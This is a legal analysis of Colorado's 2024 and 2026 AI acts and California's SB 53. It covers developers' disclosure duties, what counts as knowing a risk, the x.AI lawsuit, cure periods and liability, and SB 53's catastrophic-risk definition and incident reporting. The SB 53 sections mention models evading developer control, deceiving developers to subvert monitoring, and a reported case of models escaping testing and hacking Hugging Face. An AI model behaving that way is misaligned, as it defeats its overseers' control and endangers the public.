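The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" seems to have disappeared mainly because legislators dropped the duties that relied on it. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments among the controversial requirements left out of the new law. All three concerned "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. The duty that remains for developers is mainly to hand over information, which is easier for a company to do with information it already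 has than with information it should have discovered.

Part of the sponsors' case for this approach is in the act, which includes a finding that consumers should receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. A person who loses a job or is denied a loan would learn that an automated tool was used in the decision, could correct wrong data and could ask a human to reconsider. Existing law would still apply if the decision was discriminatory.

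Legislators also had to decide who would be liable when an AI tool discriminated. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the language Polis released in March held developers liable if their tools discriminated when customers used them as designed. Customers who modified a tool, or used it in a way the developer did not intend, would be liable instead. The 2026 Colorado Act divides liability in largely the same way.

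### The x.AI lawsuit

In April 2026 x.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court to block the 2024 Colorado Act. The company makes six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). x.AI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. It says the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change its training data and its system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to suit the state's opinions.

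ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* reports that x.AI also calls the act unconstitutionally vague, meaning too unclear for people to know what it requires. That claim would be hard to make against the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", because judges have long applied the idea in negligence cases. x.AI could reply that barge owners and drivers have well-established precautions to follow, whereas AI developers still disagree about which harms to expect. That reply would be more persuasive for a general chatbot than for hiring software, because federal agencies have compared different groups' pass rates in hiring since 1978.

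The Justice Department joined the case against Colorado on April 24, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. Weiser, whom Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes as "already skeptical of the Act", then joined x.AI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case.

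A magistrate judge granted the pause on April 27. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the order barred Colorado from opening investigations under the 2024 Colorado Act into any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction. If a company broke the act in July 2026, the state could not investigate that violation even after that period ended, unless the court changed its order.

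The deadline for x.AI's request is harder to work out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave the company 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces or amends it. HR Dive (2026), a news site for personnel managers, takes this to mean that either new rules or a new law would start the 28 days. On that reading, the request would have been due by June 11, 2026, 28 days after Polis signed the new law. Baker McKenzie's summary refers instead to rules that implement either the old act or its successor. Under that version, if the attorney general adopted his rules on the last permitted day, January 1, 2027, x.AI would have until January 29. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

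The 2026 Colorado Act removes much of what x.AI complained about. It contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also excludes a chatbot that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for decisions about jobs, loans and the other covered subjects, and if its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in those decisions. The 2024 Colorado Act had a similar exclusion, but only for chatbots whose policies prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. x.AI could object to that condition as control over Grok's output, but it has much less to object to in the new condition about policies. The company might still argue that the new disclosure duties compel speech, but it would probably have to amend its complaint.

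### Which act applied in the second half of 2026?

The postponed duties of the 2024 Colorado Act began on June 30, 2026, almost seven weeks after Polis signed the law replacing them, because the repeal did not take effect at once. Under section 5 of the enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), only a few provisions took effect on passage, including the instructions to the attorney general to write rules. The rest, including the repeal, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day.

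The 2024 Colorado Act was therefore still law from June 30 to December 31, 2026, and its duties formally applied. The Colorado Department of Law treated it as current law in August 2026, when the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) relied on section 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205" for some of its power to make rules. But the April order kept the attorney general from investigating violations. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the Act "never implemented", which is accurate as a description of practice.

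The 2026 Colorado Act takes effect on January 1. Section 5 does not make that date conditional on the attorney general finishing his rules by then, though Davis Polk writes that the Act takes effect "provided" he does. If the rules were late, companies would probably have to comply without them.

The April order concerned the 2024 Colorado Act and may not prevent enforcement of the new one. Weiser seems to expect that he can enforce the new act. In October his department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, a promise that would have had little purpose if a court order already stopped him.

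### What developers must disclose

The table compares what developers had to document or report under the 2024 Colorado Act with what the 2026 Colorado Act requires.

| Subject | 2024 Colorado Act | 2026 Colorado Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | "Reasonably foreseeable uses" and "known harmful or inappropriate uses" | "Intended uses" and "known harmful or inappropriate uses" |
| Limitations and risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of algorithmic discrimination | "Known limitations", including "known risks" and circumstances in which customers should not use the tool |
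| Training data | High-level summaries of the type of data | Categories of data, including personal data, "to the extent known" |
| Evaluation | How the developer evaluated performance and the mitigation of discrimination | No equivalent |
| Measures against risks | What the developer had done about known or reasonably foreseeable risks | Only notice of changes to risk mitigation |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of actual or likely discrimination | No equivalent |

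Both acts cover "known harmful or inappropriate uses," but developers no longer have to describe unintended uses they could foresee. If a vendor could predict that landlords would try its warehouse screener on tenants, it does not have to mention this unless it knows that such a use is harmful or inappropriate.

The change to limitations and risks matters more, because it both narrows and widens what a developer must disclose. A developer can now leave out a risk it has not discovered. But "known risks" also covers more than the risks of algorithmic discrimination that the old wording singled out. A vendor that knows its screener often misreads scanned résumés, or scores the same applicant differently on different days, must disclose this even if the errors affect every group equally. The new list could be longer than the old one for a developer that tests thoroughly.

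"To the extent known" mostly helps developers that build on another company's model and never see its training data. A developer that collected its own data could hardly claim not to know what categories it contains. The phrase also limits what a developer must describe, and doesn't require the developer to find out more.

Developers owe these disclosures only if they marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence a consequential decision. Any one of these is enough, because the list uses "or". If salespeople recommend the screener for promotions, the vendor's duties cover promotions even if its contracts mention only hiring. The old phrase "intended and contracted uses" left this unclear. The new act still uses that phrase in one provision, but no longer to define a duty of care.

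Developers must keep compliance records for at least three years. They may withhold trade secrets and legally protected information. If they withhold information that a deployer needs for its notices to consumers, they must tell the deployer that they have done so.

### What counts as knowing

The disclosure duties refer to what is "known", but the definition of a "material update" covers any new version that a developer "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs, performance or stated intended use. Suppose the vendor replaces the language model inside its screener without checking how the scores change. It must notify its customers within a reasonable time, because a careful vendor would expect the scores to change. It does not have to report that the new version rejects more women if it has not discovered this. However, the notice gives employers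 a reason to compare the results themselves.

This definition also helps to interpret "known" in the rest of the act. It lists "knows" and "reasonably should know" as alternatives, so "known risks" probably excludes risks that the developer should have known about but didn't. The attorney general could answer that another provision says "actual knowledge", so "known" must mean something wider. The narrower reading seems stronger because it also fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But the attorney general could still argue wilful blindness, meaning that the developer deliberately avoided learning about a risk.

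The exclusion for companies whose components end up in covered tools uses the term "actual knowledge." A related provision applies the developer's duties when the developer "becomes aware" that customers are using its tool for consequential decisions in a way consistent with the tool's intended and contracted uses. An email from a customer could therefore be important evidence that a company knew its product was part of a covered tool, and of when it knew.

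The legislature also removed foreseeability from the rules on modified systems. Under the 2024 Colorado Act, a deliberate change counted as substantial if it created a new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Such a change now counts as substantial if it materially changes the tool's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. An employer that adds automated scoring of video interviews to a hiring screener may avoid becoming a developer if the tool's use stays the same, even though the addition creates an obvious new risk.

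### Sixty days to correct a violation

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights in the 2026 Colorado Act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and individuals get no new right to sue. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the Department of Law would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is little money for supervising every company in the state that uses the tools the act covers, so enforcement will probably depend heavily on complaints.

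If the attorney general considers a cure possible, he must send the company a notice of violation before suing, and the 60-day cure period starts when the company receives it. Many violations of the disclosure duties are easy to cure. For example, a developer that left out a known limitation can send its customers a corrected document. A deployer that failed to explain a rejection could send the explanation late, but by then it might have hired someone else, and the applicant would have lost the chance to have a human reconsider the decision first.

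The attorney general does not have to offer the 60 days if he "finds and can demonstrate" that a company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. This exception could apply unusually often to the duty to disclose known risks. To prove a violation, the state must show that the developer knew of the risk and left it out, and the same evidence would largely show that it did so knowingly. The developer might reply that its engineers knew about the risk but the employee who wrote the document did not. It might also argue that a "knowing" violation requires knowing that the omission was unlawful. The act does not define "knowingly" or specify how many violations count as "repeatedly".

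Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber wants the attorney general to adopt a rule limiting the two terms to systemic or uncorrected violations. That would protect a company that made one clerical mistake, but it could also give a company 60 days to correct a single deliberate omission, which is hard to reconcile with the word "knowingly".

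If a violation is discovered after the attorney general has sued, the court may reduce the penalty for a company that corrects it within 60 days of written notice. The attorney general must report each January, starting in 2028, on how many actions he filed and how many cure periods he offered. All of these provisions, including the cure period and the reporting requirement, expire on January 1, 2030, so legislators can count on only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

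### Who pays in a discrimination suit

The 2026 Colorado Act has no equivalent of the old law's presumption of reasonable care or its defense for companies that found and cured their own violations. It expressly provides that compliance does not excuse a violation of any other law; neither does using an automated tool. A vendor could therefore disclose every risk it knew about and still lose a discrimination suit, for example under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

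In such suits, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers by their "relative fault for the violation". Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor, which never compared men's and women's pass rates, and 30% to the employer, which ignored complaints. If neither is liable for the other's share, the vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The 2026 Colorado Act does not itself make each company liable for the whole amount, but it does not change existing law on that point.

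Foreseeability could become relevant again at this stage, because the act does not define "relative fault". A court could reasonably consider what each company should have anticipated and how easily it could have prevented the harm. The vendor's failure to test would then matter, even though it had no duty to disclose a risk it had not discovered. The act also leaves product liability law in place, so an injured person might argue in a product liability claim that the risk was knowable.

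A developer is liable in these suits only to the extent that its tool materially influenced the decision and the customer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a landlord uses the warehouse screener on tenants without the vendor's encouragement, the landlord alone is responsible. Contracts generally cannot change who is liable. A clause that makes the employer pay for the vendor's own discriminatory acts, or the vendor pay for the employer's, is void, although either company may buy insurance.

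### The hiring screener under the new act

Suppose again that the vendor's screener passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The vendor must disclose this gap to the employer as a known risk if it found the gap in a test before the first sale, but if it never tested the screener, it has no such result to disclose. The state could argue that a vendor that has read general warnings about sex bias in hiring software already knows of the risk, but the vendor would reply that it knew nothing about this product. The employer no longer has to run a risk program, assess the screener's impact or review it each year. Its duties are to applicants. It must tell them that it uses the screener and, within 30 days of each rejection, explain the decision and the screener's role to the 1,490 people who did not pass. Those people can ask for their personal data, correct errors and, where commercially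 reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the decision. Because each explanation concerns one person, it may not reveal that women passed less often. If the employer later discovers unlawful discrimination, neither it nor the vendor has to tell the attorney general. Rejected women can still sue both companies under existing discrimination law, but they may first have to discover the gap in pass rates themselves.

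### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on the explanations deployers give after an adverse decision, and on consumers' rights to correction and human review. Rules on developers' disclosures are optional. The attorney general's department filed its first draft on August 11, 2026, published a revised one on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26, just over two months before the deadline.

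The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), drafted in August, would require developers to describe known limitations and risks so that deployers have "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of them. A one-line warning of possible bias would probably not be enough if the vendor had measured a particular gap. Developers should also explain how to monitor the tool, including by analyzing aggregate data where appropriate. An employer that followed these instructions might find the gap between men and women even if the vendor had not. Its explanations to rejected applicants would have to give the principal reasons and, if a score was among them, the score.

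The rules will also affect which tools the act covers. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two interpretations of "materially influence". The first would exclude a tool's output only if its effect on the decision was trivial. The second could exclude it if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. If a recruiter glances at the screener's score but relies mainly on a long interview, the first would probably cover the screener and the second might not. The October draft adopted the second, but added a presumption that the output influenced the decision whenever the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision agreed with it.

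Crenshaw welcomes the second version but objects to the presumption, because a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it. This is a fair objection to what triggers the presumption, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that a qualified person independently reviewed substantial other information. Without some presumption, the state would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

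The Chamber also objects to the October draft's presumption that a deployer knows where its vendor got the personal data the deployer used. Deployers would have to name those sources. The Chamber argues that tracing every source may be impossible for companies that make many decisions, and that the act requires less detail. The presumption would leave the employer to ask the vendor, since the employer has a contract with the vendor and a rejected applicant does not.

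Business groups at the hearing asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the rules are final or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It notes that a promise to focus on egregious violations does not bind the attorney general. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, written for employers, Fisher Phillips said the August draft went "well beyond the statute".

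Consumer advocates consider the draft rules too weak. In a joint comment, the privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the rules a positive step. But Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Her concern is partly justified, because under the act a deployer that gives every required notice does not have to check whether its tool discriminates. Discrimination law gives the deployer a reason to check only if it thinks someone might sue.

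The department has also asked whether developers should have to disclose the tests they ran, including methods and results, and whether those that ran no tests should have to say so. The department's statement of purpose lists testing as a subject of the rule on developers' disclosures, but the August text of that rule does not mention it. Developers could object that the act requires them to disclose known limitations, not their testing history. The department could answer that a developer knows whether it has tested its product, and that a lack of testing is a limitation. Such a rule would not require testing, but an employer choosing between two screening tools could see that one vendor had never tested for bias.

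## Does California's SB 53 require developers to find catastrophic risks?

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but it does not directly order any developer to find them. Under the 2024 Colorado Act, a company could be at fault just for overlooking a foreseeable risk. Under SB 53, a developer that overlooks one breaks the law only if it also departs from its own plan, publishes a deficient or misleading document, or fails to make a required report.

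The act covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### The parts of the definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in one long sentence, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the enacted text. A risk must meet all of these conditions:

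- It is "foreseeable and material".
- It is a risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm reaches one of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

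A model can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its only cause. Its contribution is material if it solves a step in making a nerve agent that terrorists couldn't solve themselves, but trivial if it only translates a shopping list for terrorists who already know how to make the agent. Because the definition includes "storage", a developer could create a catastrophic risk without releasing anything, for example by storing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) where thieves can copy them.

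The thresholds leave out some large disasters. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, and the act has no rule for combining them. Deaths and serious injuries are probably counted together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. Property can be intangible, which should include data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count.

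The "single incident" condition matters most for crimes that consist of many small acts. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. The developer could argue that these were 20,000 incidents. The state could reply that one agent carrying out one fraud is one incident, and cite a clause requiring courts to interpret the act liberally. The drafting history favors the developer. In July 2025 the bill still covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" were later deleted, and courts often infer from such a deletion that the legislature wanted a narrower law.

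The list of conduct narrows the definition further. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated a drug dose and killed 60 patients, the risk would probably not be catastrophic under the act, no matter how foreseeable it was. The mistake would not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. Calling it murder or assault would also be difficult, because those crimes normally require a mental state such as intent, and the act provides no way to judge a model's mental state.

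The definition also excludes an attack in which a human hacker uses a model to write malicious code and directs it step by step, because a person is supervising the model. The July text was broader and covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". For weapons, the final text still covers models that help a human.

The act also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. One exclusion covers information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A model that repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook therefore does not create a catastrophic risk under the act. If a model combines facts from forty papers and corrects the mistakes that would have ruined a batch, the developer could argue that every fact was public. The state would have the better argument, that no public source contained the working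 procedure. A second committee analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) from September, supports the state's reading by contrasting a search engine that points someone to information with a model that synthesizes the information and guides the user.

The other exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The software exclusion mostly repeats the main definition, though it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

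### "Foreseeable and material", without "known" or "reasonably"

The definition does not use the word "known", so a risk can count as catastrophic even if the developer is unaware of it. For example, a developer might never test whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, even though other laboratories have shown that comparable models can. That risk is foreseeable, but a definition limited to known risks would not cover it.

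SB 53 leaves out "known", but this probably excludes very few risks. In the 2024 Colorado Act, the word covered flaws that a company discovered by chance and no reasonable company would have anticipated. Once a developer discovers such a flaw, it can foresee the harm, so the risk becomes foreseeable under SB 53.

The absence of "reasonably" leaves more room for argument. A state lawyer could argue that the legislature omitted it on purpose, since it used "reasonable" elsewhere in SB 53, for instance for reporting schedules and whistleblowers' beliefs. "Foreseeable" might then include remote dangers that only an unusually imaginative developer would think of. A developer might argue instead that the word covers only what its own staff could have foreseen. The ordinary negligence standard seems a better reading than either, since section 3 of the Restatement also uses "foreseeable" without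 "reasonably". A court would probably read the word as "reasonably foreseeable", and it could use "material" to exclude far-fetched risks.

The risks a reasonable developer would anticipate also change quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers might once have called such an escape speculative, but that would be hard to argue now.

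Materiality usually depends on both likelihood and severity, but SB 53 already sets a high minimum for severity, so "material" here must mainly concern likelihood. A court that weighed the two against each other, as in securities law, could still accept a lower probability for a $100 billion disaster than for a $1 billion one. The act does not specify a probability, so a developer that dismisses a risk as too unlikely has to defend its own cutoff.

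The likelihood of a disaster and the model's contribution to it are separate conditions, although people sometimes merge them. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes a letter supporting the bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In it, Anthropic described catastrophic risks as ones that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to mass casualties. Under that wording, a one-in-a-billion danger might qualify if the model's contribution would be large. The enacted definition would exclude it unless the risk itself was material.

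### A framework instead of a duty of care

SB 53 uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in a definition, but no provision requires developers to take reasonable care to avoid such a risk. The act also does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

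The provision on thresholds comes closest to requiring developers to look for risks. It requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for identifying whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "could" is useful because a developer has to examine a capability before it can judge whether the risk is material.

But the act sets no threshold and prescribes no test, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose one developer promises to give every new model 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and to delay release if the model outscores specialists. Another promises only that senior staff will consider each model's biological capabilities. Both frameworks may be lawful. If the first developer skips the questions for one release, it violates its framework and therefore the act. If the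 second developer's staff meet for half an hour and test nothing, the state may not be able to identify a promise they broke.

SB 53 appears to rule out a framework that only explains that the developer does not assess catastrophic risks. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document without any such protocols would not fit that definition. The Assembly Committee's September analysis suggests a looser requirement, describing the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage these risks. A framework that ignored loss of control would also be vulnerable to challenge, since one of the ten subjects includes models that circumvent oversight. The state would have a much weaker case against a framework that addressed every subject but overlooked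 one way for a model to cause harm.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), gives two reasons for this approach: developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and their disclosures should give lawmakers evidence for later rules. These are good reasons to let developers design tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is not a technical question.

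*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act gives the state no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's government has since moved closer to its critics' position. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing. These are proposals, and developers still choose their own thresholds.

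### Reports on models and internal use

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic facts in this report, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and does not have to mention catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If its framework provides for a test of biological capabilities, the developer must summarize the result whether it is good or bad, but without such a test it has no result to report. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can.

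Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The word "any" limits the duty, because a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. But a developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, so a developer that promised quarterly tests and ran none would have violated its framework. The public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

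### Incidents that nobody could foresee

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

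| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Depends on "catastrophic risk"? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Some harm, but the amount is unclear | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None | Yes, it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

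Suppose a model helps someone make a new kind of biological weapon that kills 60 people, and the developer proves that nobody could have foreseen this. Read literally, the act would not require a report, because an unforeseeable risk is not a "catastrophic risk" and the developer did not lose control of the model or its weights. This would be a strange result, since regulators most need to hear about disasters that nobody expected.

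A court could avoid it by describing the risk more generally. Hardly anyone could have predicted that particular weapon, but developers have long known that a model might help someone make some kind of biological weapon. The legislature mentioned biological attacks in its findings. The more general description seems better suited to a reporting duty, which is meant to inform the government, not to assign blame.

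The provision is also unclear about attacks that partly fail. If a weapon that could have killed thousands kills five people, a developer might argue that no catastrophic risk materialized because the toll did not exceed 50. The state could answer that the provision covers "harm resulting from" such a risk and sets no separate minimum for that harm.

Less deadly incidents can fall outside all four categories. An AI agent might escape from a test environment and break into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing anything near $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to report this only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2025 text would have covered a loss of control that damaged property. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials for recommendations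 on widening the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk separately, using "foundation model" where the main definition uses "frontier model". They therefore also cover a frontier developer's general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" or that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules. An employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

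Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the wording on danger inherently subjective. They had a point, because an employee may struggle to judge whether a risk is likely enough to be material. Reporting a violation is often safer than reporting a danger, because an engineer who learns that the developer skipped a promised test can report this without deciding whether a catastrophe is foreseeable.

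SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. One amendment removed contractors, so an outside tester who discovers a dangerous capability has no protection under these provisions. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

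### False and misleading statements

Frontier developers, whatever their revenue, may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

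The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Its executives believe this, but nobody has tested the model. They may have acted in good faith, but the state could argue that a reasonable developer would have run a test, or at least consulted a biologist, before making such a broad claim. This requirement brings back something close to the negligence standard, but only for what the developer asserts. If the developer truthfully wrote that it had not tested for biological risks, the state would have no case under the ban.

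A statement can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, a developer might publish three tests that its model passed and leave out a fourth that it failed. The exception would not protect the developer if the people who wrote the statement knew about the fourth test. If they did not know, a court would have to consider whether they should have asked the testing team. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to check what their staff have found before publishing, even though no provision expressly requires this.

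### What the state can penalize

The attorney general alone can seek civil penalties, and only against a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document, or produces one that does not comply with the act;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

SB 53 does not list failing to find a catastrophic risk among the violations it penalizes. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear, for example, whether a developer that skips the same promised test for four models has committed one violation or four.

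The trade groups objected that a maximum penalty of $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. SB 53 has no cure period, unlike the 2026 Colorado Act. Their objection to the penalty seems overstated, because a court that followed the act would penalize a minor error lightly. The maximum may be too low for serious violations. It is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and delaying the release of a major model to finish a test could easily cost more.

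Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore ignore these duties without facing a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general might try to enforce them through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. Under the whistleblower provisions, however, employees can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them, and a court can award attorney's fees to those who win.

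### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee's September analysis, developers would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, in effect a duty of reasonable care. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk". The bill digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, mentions the risk that a model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm" and yearly independent audits from 2026.

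Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that a developer missed a danger that a careful developer would have found, but it would have had to persuade a court of what careful developers do, in a field with few settled practices. SB 53 makes some cases easier because the state can compare a developer's conduct with what the developer promised in its written framework. But the state cannot object that the promise was too modest unless the framework contains so little that it does not comply with the act.

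The maximum penalties were also higher. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passages of the veto message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence, and that it did not rest on enough evidence about how AI was developing. He did not object in those passages to judging developers by what was reasonable. SB 53 does not fully answer the first objection, because it too covers only models trained with enormous computing power, and it reserves most duties for developers that also have high revenue.

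After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The exclusion for publicly available information follows the same idea. The report also discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. On July 9, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would become a transparency law based on the report.

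The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" was already in the July text, and legislators never changed it. They changed almost everything around it:

| Subject | July 2025 text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Dangerous conduct | Separate definition of "dangerous capability" | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
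| Crimes by a model | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Published plan | Testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| False statements | No exception | Exception for good faith and reasonableness |

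The lower casualty threshold widened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed the bill. The July committee had also added yearly independent audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own plans. By September, legislators had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes them to lobbying by the technology industry.

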